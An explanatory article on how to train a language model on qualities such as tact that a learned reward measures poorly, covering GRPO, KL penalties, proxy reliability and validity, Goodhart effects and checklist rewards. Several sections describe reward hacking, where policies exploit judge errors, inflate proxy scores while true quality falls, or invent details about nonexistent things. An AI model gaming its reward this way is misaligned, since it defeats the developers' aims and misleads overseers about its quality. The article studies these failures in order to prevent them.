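# How to treat qualities that a learned reward cannot measure

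## What does it mean that a reward cannot measure a quality?

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then adjust how it answers people, and they do much of this through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For some tasks, developers can score answers with an exact test, such as checking a sum or running a program's tests. Most of what people want from an assistant has no such test, so developers use a learned reward, which is a score from a second model built to imitate human judgement.

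A learned reward works much better for some qualities than for others. Suppose a woman asks an AI health assistant what "atypical cells" means in her biopsy report. The answer should be accurate. It should also be tactful, which here means that it doesn't frighten her needlessly, dismiss her worry or talk down to her. Two doctors who check the answer against medical knowledge will usually agree on whether it is accurate, but they may well disagree on whether it is tactful.

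### How a policy learns from a score

The model being trained is called the policy. In each round it receives a prompt and writes several responses, and a scorer gives each response a number. The scorer may be a reward model, which has learned from many pairs of answers which one people preferred in each pair, or a judge, which is a language model that grades the response according to written instructions, often with a list of criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) comes close to the example. Its method selects the relevant criteria for each health question, a judge grades several candidate answers on them, and training moves the policy towards the answers with higher marks. The policy usually receives one reward for the whole response, so that single number has to reflect accuracy, tact, length and every other quality. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based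 LLM Reasoning*, write this as a reward of zero at every word fragment except the last.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to turn the scores into an update, compares the responses to one prompt with each other. Each response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers about the biopsy score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the last.

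Because only differences within the group count, a judge that gives all four answers the same mark for tact teaches the policy nothing about tact. The division also makes scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce exactly the same advantages as the widely spread scores above. If those small gaps are only grading noise, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose scores barely vary, and that one variant of GRPO drops it for this reason.

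Repeated many thousands of times, such updates can carry the policy far from the model it started as. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of that starting model, the reference policy, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward (the letters stand for Kullback–Leibler, after the statisticians who devised the underlying measure). Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where KL is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of (probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference policy). A response that has become ten times as probable as it was contributes about 2.3 to that average. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small β leaves it freer to pursue reward. The penalty takes no account of content. A change in tact and a change in punctuation cost the same if they shift the probabilities equally.

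### Four ways the measurement fails

Someone who says that a reward "cannot measure" tact could mean several things, and these call for different fixes.

*Graders disagree.* *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a study in which 594 untrained Americans rated short excerpts of medical conversations, four raters to an excerpt, on qualities such as the doctor's warmth and empathy. Agreement between raters was poor, between 0.24 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Carelessness is probably not the main explanation, because each rater answered similar questions about the same excerpt in much the same way. The raters had steady but different impressions, so a reward model trained on their ratings has no single opinion to imitate. Such ratings have low reliability, which is the degree to which repeated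 or independent gradings of the same output agree.

*The score tracks something else.* Such a score lacks validity, the degree to which a score tracks the quality it is named after. The classic example is a score that tracks length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics questions, where an answer can grow longer without becoming less correct. They checked how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, first when the correct answer had about 170 words and then when it had about 480. Length made a significant difference in all five. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, favoured short answers instead and could rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

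A score can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. Suppose a judge grades tact by counting sympathetic phrases. One answer to the woman with the biopsy says "I'm so sorry" three times and then lists cancer survival rates she never asked about. Another calmly explains that atypical cells are not the same as cancer and suggests what to ask her doctor. The judge gives the first answer 3 and the second 0, and it will give those same scores on every run, even though the second answer is more tactful.

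In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a thermometer stuck at one reading, and then measure how far real judges resemble it. They tested whether judges could detect overclaiming, where a scientific statement goes further than its evidence. They made small edits to such statements, some of which changed the degree of overclaiming and some of which didn't, and human annotators decided the direction of each change. Across seven judges set to comparable levels of steadiness, the verdict stayed the same on 94.5% of the edits that didn't affect overclaiming, but it changed on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A developer who had checked only for consistency would have passed these judges. The figures for tact could be better or worse.

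Validity also comes in degrees and has several parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses criteria from earlier work on measurement, including whether a score covers all relevant aspects of the quality, whether it correlates with other measurements of it, and whether it predicts what the quality should predict. The phrase-counter fails on coverage because most of tact lies in what a person chooses to say and when.

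*The score works until a policy trains against it.* The score that training optimises is a proxy, something that stands in for the quality wanted. A proxy can be decent on ordinary answers and bad on the answers that training goes on to produce. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on medical questions with a small, cheap judge that ticked off criteria. On the untrained model's answers this judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria, a level many developers would accept. The researchers then followed the criteria for which the judge was newly giving credit as training went on. Early in training the whole panel rejected 39% of those new credits, and by the end 65%. (The 82.9% covers all criteria and the later figures only new credits, so the comparison that matters is between 39 and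 65.)

Researchers call this reward hacking, where the proxy rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. It requires no intent to cheat, because GRPO reinforces an answer that scored well through a grader's mistake as much as one that deserved the same score. Pan and colleagues add that these mistakes multiply because a reward model learns from a finite set of outputs and has to extrapolate as the changing policy produces text less and less like that set.

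*The outcome comes too late.* Perhaps the answer's tact should ultimately be judged by whether the woman goes to her follow-up appointment three months later. A clinic could record that exactly, but GRPO needs a number for every response before the next update, and the policy will have been replaced long before the appointment. The woman also read only one of the four answers, so the other three will never have an outcome, however long developers wait. Developers therefore rely on graders' impressions, and Lambert points out that this assumes ratings given in a controlled setting mirror what later users want. Graders could agree completely about the biopsy answer and all be wrong about its effect. Quicker signals exist, such as a user asking for a new answer or closing the page, but Lambert warns that a strong optimiser may exploit those too.

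### Accuracy and tact in the health assistant

Several medical studies have had people grade chatbots' answers for both correctness and bedside manner. The graders rate empathy, which is the closest numerical measure of tact. The two overlap, but an empathetic answer can still give a prognosis too abruptly.

Evaluators mostly agree about accuracy. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reports an agreement of 0.85 among three physicians who scored the answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions*, three evaluators of answers about jaw surgery reached 0.93 on clinical appropriateness and 0.64 on empathy. The gap was narrower for kidney disease in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, where agreement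 was 0.65 on accuracy, 0.55 on empathy and 0.85 on safety. These studies use different agreement statistics, so their figures are less comparable between studies than within one.

The lowest agreement on empathy comes from *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, where clinicians rated answers about emergency care. Their agreement on empathy and professionalism was slightly below zero, which looks like chance. But most of the ratings were favourable, and when nearly all answers get similar marks, this kind of statistic comes out low almost regardless of how closely the raters agree. The same clinicians also failed to agree on whether the answers were complete. By contrast, in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, on vitamin D deficiency in children, five raters agreed almost as well on empathic communication (0.88)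 as on accuracy (0.90). Disagreement about tact is therefore common but not inevitable, and it probably depends a good deal on the exact question graders have to answer.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for that last guess. Three communication experts graded 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions, and their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. It was fairly high (0.69) on whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or encouraged the other person to say more, but only 0.43 on whether the supporter demonstrated understanding. The experts could see advice and questions on the page, but they had to infer understanding.

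Even accuracy can be checked only fairly well, so its contrast with tact is one of degree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined a large collection of health conversations with written grading criteria and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about the borderline ones.

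### Two defaults and three treatments

A developer who can measure accuracy well but tact poorly has two easy options. One is to add the tact score to the reward anyway, but training then reinforces the score's errors as strongly as tact itself. The other is to reward only what can be checked, but then nothing stops the model from becoming less tactful when that raises its reward.

There are three alternatives to these defaults. A checklist breaks tact into narrower items that a judge can verify, such as whether the answer includes a prognosis nobody asked for. A neutral constraint keeps tact at or above a set level while the model is rewarded for other things. With an example bank, developers postpone measuring tact and store answers that people have judged tactful or tactless until they have enough to build and test a score.

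### What counts as a neutral constraint

The word "neutral" could describe any of three arrangements. In what follows, R is the policy's average reward from everything except tact, q is the average tact of its responses, and q₀ is the level of tact the developer has set, perhaps that of the reference policy.

- With a floor, training maximises R subject to q ≥ q₀.
- With a fixed level, training maximises R subject to q staying within a small margin ε of q₀, on either side.
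- With an indifferent reward, two responses to the same prompt that differ only in tact receive the same reward, and there is no condition on q.

Suppose the reference policy averages 6 out of 10 for tact, and the developer sets q₀ at 6. The floor rules out a policy that averages 5, however accurate it is. It allows policies that average 6 and 8, but the one at 8 gets no extra reward. A fixed level with a margin of 0.5 rules out the policy at 8 as well. This makes sense if the developer distrusts the measure and suspects that a jump from 6 to 8 is more likely to be gushing than real improvement. The indifferent reward allows all three policies.

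From here on, a neutral constraint means a condition that a quality must not fall below a set level, or must not move away from it, and exceeding that level earns nothing. Only the floor and the fixed level are neutral constraints. Both apply to the policy's average, so one blunt answer doesn't breach them, and both require at least a crude measurement of tact. The indifferent reward removes the direct incentive to change tact but does not hold tact in place. If tactful answers tend to be longer and the reward favours brevity, tact will tend to fall, even though no term in the reward measures tact.

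Indifference is also hard to get right. Fein and colleagues tried to make a reward model indifferent to length, meaning that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed. Their method finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates long correct answers from short ones, and removes that component before the score is computed. This reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy on the short answers. Cruder methods can make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two other methods that weakened the link between reward and length. With both methods, the reward models agreed less often with human preferences overall, and failed more than twice as often on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

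## What happens to a quality the reward omits or measures badly?

Suppose the developers of the health assistant reward accuracy and leave out tact. That reward doesn't favour tactless answers, but tact could still suffer. A model from AI research and an older one from the economics of pay both suggest that this depends on whether accuracy and tact compete for something scarce.

### A reward that leaves an attribute out

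Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that changes the world on the person's behalf. A state s lists the level of every attribute, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Every attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest.

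By Theorem 1, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. Suppose tact is missing from the proxy and the final state still contains slightly more than the minimum. Lowering tact slightly would free resources that the robot could spend on slightly more accuracy. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the earlier state was not final. Any gain in accuracy, however small, is enough, because the proxy gives tact no weight.

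That outcome may be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very bad. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it becomes arbitrarily bad. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, given some conditions on the shape of U and C. When the condition holds, a robot optimising any incomplete proxy ends below any given utility level, whatever optimisation method it uses, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also shows that when compactness fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit without utility staying low.

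The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Here is one path the system could take from a start with high diversity and well-being:

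| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy is useful at first but harmful later. In the last step it rises by 0.14 while utility falls by almost 2. Utility falls no further because squaring makes a negative level use as many resources as a positive level of the same size. The unlimited losses of Theorem 2 require an attribute that can keep falling and keep freeing resources. Tact in a short medical answer probably can't do that, so the more realistic worry is that it will slide towards the bottom of its range.

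Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work within their model. In Proposition 2, the robot holds the omitted attributes at their starting levels, and the proxy is the person's own utility function with those levels filled in. The proxy then equals utility, so raising one raises the other. This is a fixed-level constraint with a margin of zero. A floor at the starting levels would also work, because utility rises with every attribute and an omitted one that ends above its starting level can only help. They warn that it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, though developers who worry about a quality such as tact have at least identified that one.

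The other remedy is for the person to check the state at regular intervals and replace the proxy when necessary. This fails without further assumptions, because a robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up omitted attributes only to gain more of the ones in the proxy. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from a little more of the attribute divided by the extra resources it uses.

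In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one until all four attributes reach 5. Theorem 3 guarantees improvement near the current state, and Proposition 4 extends this over many checks if the robot moves slowly enough between them. If the person combines both remedies, letting only the most and least sensitive attributes change at each step, the process converges on the best possible state (Proposition 5).

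But the person has to see the omitted attributes at every check. Someone would still have to judge the assistant's tact between rounds of training, though not for every response.

### How strongly to reward the measurable part

In that model the robot pursues the proxy as far as it can. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, had asked a different question about human workers: if an employer can measure only one of two tasks, how large should the bonus on it be? One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which in the example nothing measures. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

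(B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

- B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured one.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly further effort on each task becomes more costly to the worker as they do more of it.
- C₁₂ shows how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive when the tasks are substitutes and negative when they are complements, so that doing one makes the other easier.
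- r is the worker's aversion to risk, and s² is the variance of the error in measuring the first task.

With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0.8, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and r·s² = 0, the denominator is 1. If the tasks don't interact (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured task. It falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 at C₁₂ = 0.5 and to 0.28 at C₁₂ = 0.9, provided it is still best for the worker to do some of both tasks. If the tasks are complements, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the best bonus rises to 1.4. This is more than the measured task is worth by itself, because rewarding that task also leads the worker to do more of the other.

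To see why a bonus of 0.6 is better than a bonus of 1, suppose the teacher would put 0.67 units of effort into each task with no bonus. With a quadratic cost and C₁₂ = 0.5, a bonus of 1 leads the teacher to put 2 units into basic skills and none into thinking. A bonus of 0.6 leads to 1.47 units on basic skills and 0.27 on thinking. The total value of the work minus the teacher's cost is 1.87 with no bonus, 2.11 with a bonus of 0.6 and 2.00 with a bonus of 1.

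The formula fails at C₁₂ = 1, where it gives a bonus of 0.2 that is not the best one. The derivation assumes that the worker does some of both tasks and that their costs are strictly convex, but with these numbers C₁₂ = 1 makes the tasks perfect substitutes. The teacher then puts all effort into whichever task pays more, so any positive bonus on basic skills ends the teaching of thinking. If effort is always worth 1 on basic skills and 0.8 on thinking, nothing is lost by this, and the best bonus is the full 1. But if the students must have some of both, the best bonus is zero, because a teacher who gains nothing by favouring either task is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the same answer for an essential task that nobody can measure. The 1991 paper similarly finds that a fixed fee is best for a building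 contractor if the job is worthless without unmeasured qualities such as courtesy, which is close to tact.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by making competing uses of the worker's time less attractive. When the task can't be measured well, paying for it is expensive or impossible, so the employer forbids rival activities or cuts the bonuses for them. An office may ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. In their model, employers allow more personal business to workers with large bonuses, because the bonus already motivates them to do the job, and less to workers whose performance is hard to measure.

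The constraints in Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument are bans on competing activities. They do not analyse a minimum level for the unmeasured task, which an employer could hardly enforce without measuring it. Their result therefore supports a rule against volunteering a prognosis more directly than it supports a minimum level of average tact.

### What a poor score does

A developer may instead decide to put a poor tact score into the reward. The simplest description of such a score is real quality X plus an unrelated error Z. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what a high score is then worth. If X and Z both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions,

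expected quality above average = score above average × Var(X) ÷ (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. In this model it is also the correlation between two independent gradings of the same outputs, a measure of reliability. Suppose it is 0.3, roughly the agreement that American raters reached on doctors' warmth. Then, through what statisticians call shrinkage, an answer that scores 10 points above average will on average be only 3 points better in quality, and the other 7 points will be error.

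Even after shrinkage, a higher tact score always predicts more real tact. An answer scored 20 points above average has an expected advantage of 6 points, compared with 3 for an answer scored 10 points above. The harm comes when the developer adds the tact score to an accurate score for something else. An answer that gains 10 points on tact then ranks above one that gains 8 on accuracy, although choosing it gives up 8 points of real accuracy for an expected 3 points of real tact. Averaging the scores of four graders with independent errors would raise the reliability to about 0.63 and the expected gain in tact to 6.3 points, but it would not remove an error that all four share.

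Errors that vary from one grading to the next tend to cancel out over thousands of updates, so they mainly slow training. A policy can learn to exploit only errors that repeat, such as a reward model consistently overrating a certain phrase.

Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure what happens as training continues, an effect researchers had often noticed. Their experiment used GPT-3 models, which are now dated, but later work still uses its design. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as true quality.

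True quality first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The curves had the form

- d × (a − b·d) when the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, and
- d × (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. On the first curve, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form after sampling up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality fell away later. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early: it ended the run at an earlier point on the same curve and did not give a better curve.

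Gao and colleagues point out that shrinkage cannot produce this fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They also compare this with the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since a proxy that doesn't respond to a relevant feature has in effect omitted it.

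Changing the training method doesn't necessarily help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In that study, correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Errors with heavy tails, where the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, create a different problem. Suppose a tact score is usually wrong by a few points, but one answer in ten thousand contains a phrase that adds 100 undeserved points. Nearly every answer scoring 90 points above average will contain such a phrase, and its tact will be about average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of quality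 and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing.

A KL penalty does not solve this, because a policy can get a huge average reward by producing an extreme-scoring answer very rarely, which barely changes its overall probabilities. A bounded score prevents this failure, since a judge whose marks run from 0 to 10 cannot award 100 undeserved points, but a policy can still exploit the judge's smaller mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that the two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they think the independence their theorems assume probably fails in practice.

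### Do qualities of text compete?

The arguments about omission assume that qualities compete for something limited, such as a teacher's hours. It is less clear what accuracy and tact would compete for. They might compete for space, since in a 150-word answer a sentence of reassurance may take the place of a fact. But a policy can write a gentle sentence as easily as a blunt one, and some sentences are both accurate and calming, such as "Atypical cells are not the same as cancer."

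Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the economic model by giving the policy a fixed budget of computation to divide among qualities. Suppose accuracy and tact matter equally, and each grows with the square root of the computation it receives. The best split is 50–50. If half of what drives the policy is a reward that covers only accuracy, and the other half is the developer's real aims, the split becomes 80–20 in favor of accuracy. They prove that qualities outside the evaluation get no more than their best share, and generally less. They also accept that an unrewarded quality can "free-ride" on a rewarded one when the same work produces both, which weakens the effect. Their paper contains no experiments, and its result assumes that qualities compete for the budget, which is the point in question here. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation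 in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likewise assumes how different dimensions of a model's output are linked.

The best test so far comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained policies with one to two billion parameters against two proxies, neither of which distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The proxy built on the Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and the one built on Llama to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers then asked the policies factual questions and questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist.

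| Policy and training | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, before | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama policy, before | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

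Neither reward included correctness, which fell in all four cases. The size of the drop varied widely and was largest where the proxy favoured something that takes the place of an answer. Sycophancy, measured as the policies' tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested, stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting rate. Neither proxy penalised or rewarded it.

This fits the theory only in part. In Theorem 1, the robot trades away all of an omitted attribute, but a policy loses an omitted quality only if some change that raises the reward also lowers that quality. Otherwise training doesn't favor lowering it, and a KL penalty discourages changes that don't raise the reward. Overall true quality also levelled off in these experiments, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, even though 41–66% of the gain in proxy score reflected no real improvement. Wang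 and colleagues attribute the lack of a collapse to the KL penalty. The models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants.

For the health assistant, the effect on tact therefore depends largely on how the developer scores accuracy. A score that gives credit for every correct medical fact favours an answer that lists survival rates the woman never asked about, so the assistant will probably become less tactful. A score that checks only whether the statements in the answer are true is much less likely to have this effect.

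### From a paid worker to a trained policy

A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for a bonus that depends partly on luck. This is why r·s² appears in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula and why noisy measurement lowers the best bonus. A policy has no income at risk, so the natural way to apply the formula to it is to set r to zero. The numerator is unchanged, so it is still best to reward the measurable task less when it displaces something valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis does not depend on risk aversion.

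Noise still harms training, for a different reason. Wang and colleagues tried spot checks, replacing the proxy score for some responses with the true-quality score and subtracting a fine if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. They kept the expected fine constant, which in the standard economic model of deterrence should make the frequency of checks irrelevant. But when they checked 20% of responses and fined lightly, the trained policy's answers beat the original model's in 71.4% of comparisons. Checking 2% and fining heavily gave 67.2%, barely more than the 66.6% with no checks. They attribute part of the difference to the few heavily fined responses that dominated each update.

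The size of a bonus is harder to translate into GRPO, which normalizes rewards by the group's standard deviation. If accuracy is the only thing in the reward, multiplying every accuracy score by 0.6 changes nothing, so a developer who wants a weaker incentive has to raise the KL penalty or stop training earlier.

The developer also needs to know whether C₁₂ is positive or negative for accuracy and tact, because the incentive should be weaker in one case and stronger in the other. To get a rough answer, the developer could briefly train a copy of the assistant on accuracy alone and then ask people whether its answers were more tactful before or after the training.

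## How is a quality turned into a checklist?

If rewarding accuracy makes the health assistant blunter, its developer may want to include tact in the reward after all. The developer can do this with a checklist, which replaces an overall score for tact with the combined answers to narrower questions.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) build such checklists automatically. Their method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), gives every prompt its own checklist, because they doubt that a fixed set of criteria can cover everything people ask for. They had a language model write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and released the result as the WildChecklists dataset.

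### What makes a good item

Each item in an RLCF checklist is a yes/no question about a response. A response should be acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes. The items together should be comprehensive, because a bad response can pass if the list leaves something out. Each item should also be "natural", meaning that it follows from the instruction, because a good response can fail if the list adds a demand that the instruction doesn't imply.

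Viswanathan and colleagues add that items should be objective, so that a judge or a program can check them without much interpretation, and atomic, so that each covers only one aspect of quality. Both properties make grading easier, which matters because, according to earlier research they cite, giving credit wrongly often harms reinforcement learning more than withholding it wrongly.

For tact, these properties are hard to combine:

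- "Is the answer tactful?" is comprehensive, but it leaves all the interpretation to the judge.
- "Is the answer gentle and free of survival rates?" is not atomic. A gentle answer that quotes a survival rate gets the same "no" as a harsh one that does, so the policy learns nothing about gentleness from comparing them.
- "Does the answer leave out survival rates she didn't ask for?" is objective and atomic, but it covers very little of tact.

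A developer who wants objective checklist items therefore needs many of them to cover the quality, and a person or a model has to write each one.

*CM2* (2026), which applies checklists to assistants that use software tools, argues that yes/no questions make grading easier for a judge and the results steadier, because they replace open-ended scoring with classification. Each of its checklist items also comes with the evidence and conditions that count towards a pass.

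### Where the items come from

The obvious approach, direct extraction, is to show a language model the instruction and ask for a checklist. But the model may merely repeat the instruction in pieces. Given "What does 'atypical cells' mean in my biopsy report?", it might produce only "Does the answer explain what atypical cells are?" and leave out tact, because the woman's question doesn't mention it.

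Viswanathan and colleagues prefer a candidate-based method, which treats something as a requirement if a response fails without it. Four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first produce responses of varying quality to the instruction. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, then reads these responses and writes a checklist of the ways they could fail. If one of the small models answers the woman's question with a list of survival rates, the larger model can write a checklist item about that lapse of tact.

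The researchers compared the two methods by rating checklists for 50 instructions by hand. They also had GPT-4o rate checklists for 500 instructions, without showing it which method had produced each checklist.

| Rated by | Method | Natural | Objective | Comprehensive | Atomic | Preferred overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Direct | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| Researchers | Candidate-based | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
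| GPT-4o | Direct | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | Candidate-based | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

Both sets of ratings favour the candidate-based lists overall. The paper describes the trends as consistent, but they are opposite on comprehensiveness. The manual sample was small and came from the easier instructions, so it is unclear whether looking at failures produces more comprehensive lists. This uncertainty is a problem for tact, because comprehensiveness is the hardest of these properties to achieve there.

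Training on candidate-based checklists produced better models than training on direct ones. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, a 7-billion-parameter model met every constraint 71.4% of the time before training, 72.8% after training on direct checklists and 75.3% after training on candidate-based ones. On IFEval, which tests constraints such as format, its average accuracy was 77.3% before training, 76.9% with direct checklists and 78.6% with candidate-based ones. There was almost no difference between the methods on a third test, InFoBench.

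Later work also draws criteria from actual responses. *OpenRubrics* (2026) turns stored human judgements into a checklist by contrasting a response that people preferred with one they rejected. *RubricHub* (2026) combines criteria drawn from responses with criteria drawn from general principles, then makes them more demanding. Its roughly 110,000 checklists enabled Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations graded against criteria that physicians wrote.

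### Grading an item

The items in RLCF are yes/no questions, but the judge scores each one from 0 to 100. The item's final score is the average of 25 such scores. If the random errors are independent, averaging shrinks them to about a fifth of their size, but it doesn't reduce an error that the judge makes every time.

Grading every item 25 times took about four days on eight high-end processors, compared with 40 hours for five gradings per item. Five gradings worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, using fewer than 25 made the gains less consistent, and performance got noticeably worse on constraints about content and about the situation described in the prompt. The researchers conclude that steadier scores help most with difficult, ambiguous constraints. Items about tact probably belong in that group.

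Judges are poor at counting, so RLCF also uses small programs to check requirements such as "does the response contain the letter R at least three times?" A language model is instructed to write a program only when code can check the requirement exactly, and to leave everything else to the judge. The program gives 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the item's final score is the average of the program's score and the judge's.

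One example shows why RLCF averages the program's score with the judge's. A user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One response was correct, and the other was a jumble of fragments from several languages. The program accepted both as Spanish. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct response 95 and the jumble 0, but without it, the judge gave both 100.

The programs' contribution to training is less certain. On FollowBench, the model met every constraint 73.8% of the time when only the judge did the grading, 73.6% when only programs did and 75.3% with both. But when the researchers started from a model without earlier instruction training, leaving the programs out gave better results (55.3% against 51.7%). Programs are little help with tact, because they can count words or search for "survival rate" but can't tell whether a sentence is condescending.

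### Combining the scores

The model that writes the checklist also gives every item an importance weight from 0 to 100. If sₖ is a response's score on item k and wₖ is that item's weight, the response's total score is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K·s_K) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

where K is the number of items. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the top line, the weighted sum, as the general form of a checklist reward. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short checklists on the same scale. GRPO, which rescales the scores for each prompt anyway, doesn't need this step.

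The weights are harder to justify, and researchers have tried to learn them from data. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write the items and their weights after reading the conversation. The model is rewarded when its checklist scores the reply people preferred above the other reply, and again when the heaviest weight falls on the kind of support that the preferred reply used most. The checklist could then give more weight to explanation when a patient asks a factual question, and to comfort when she writes that she is scared.

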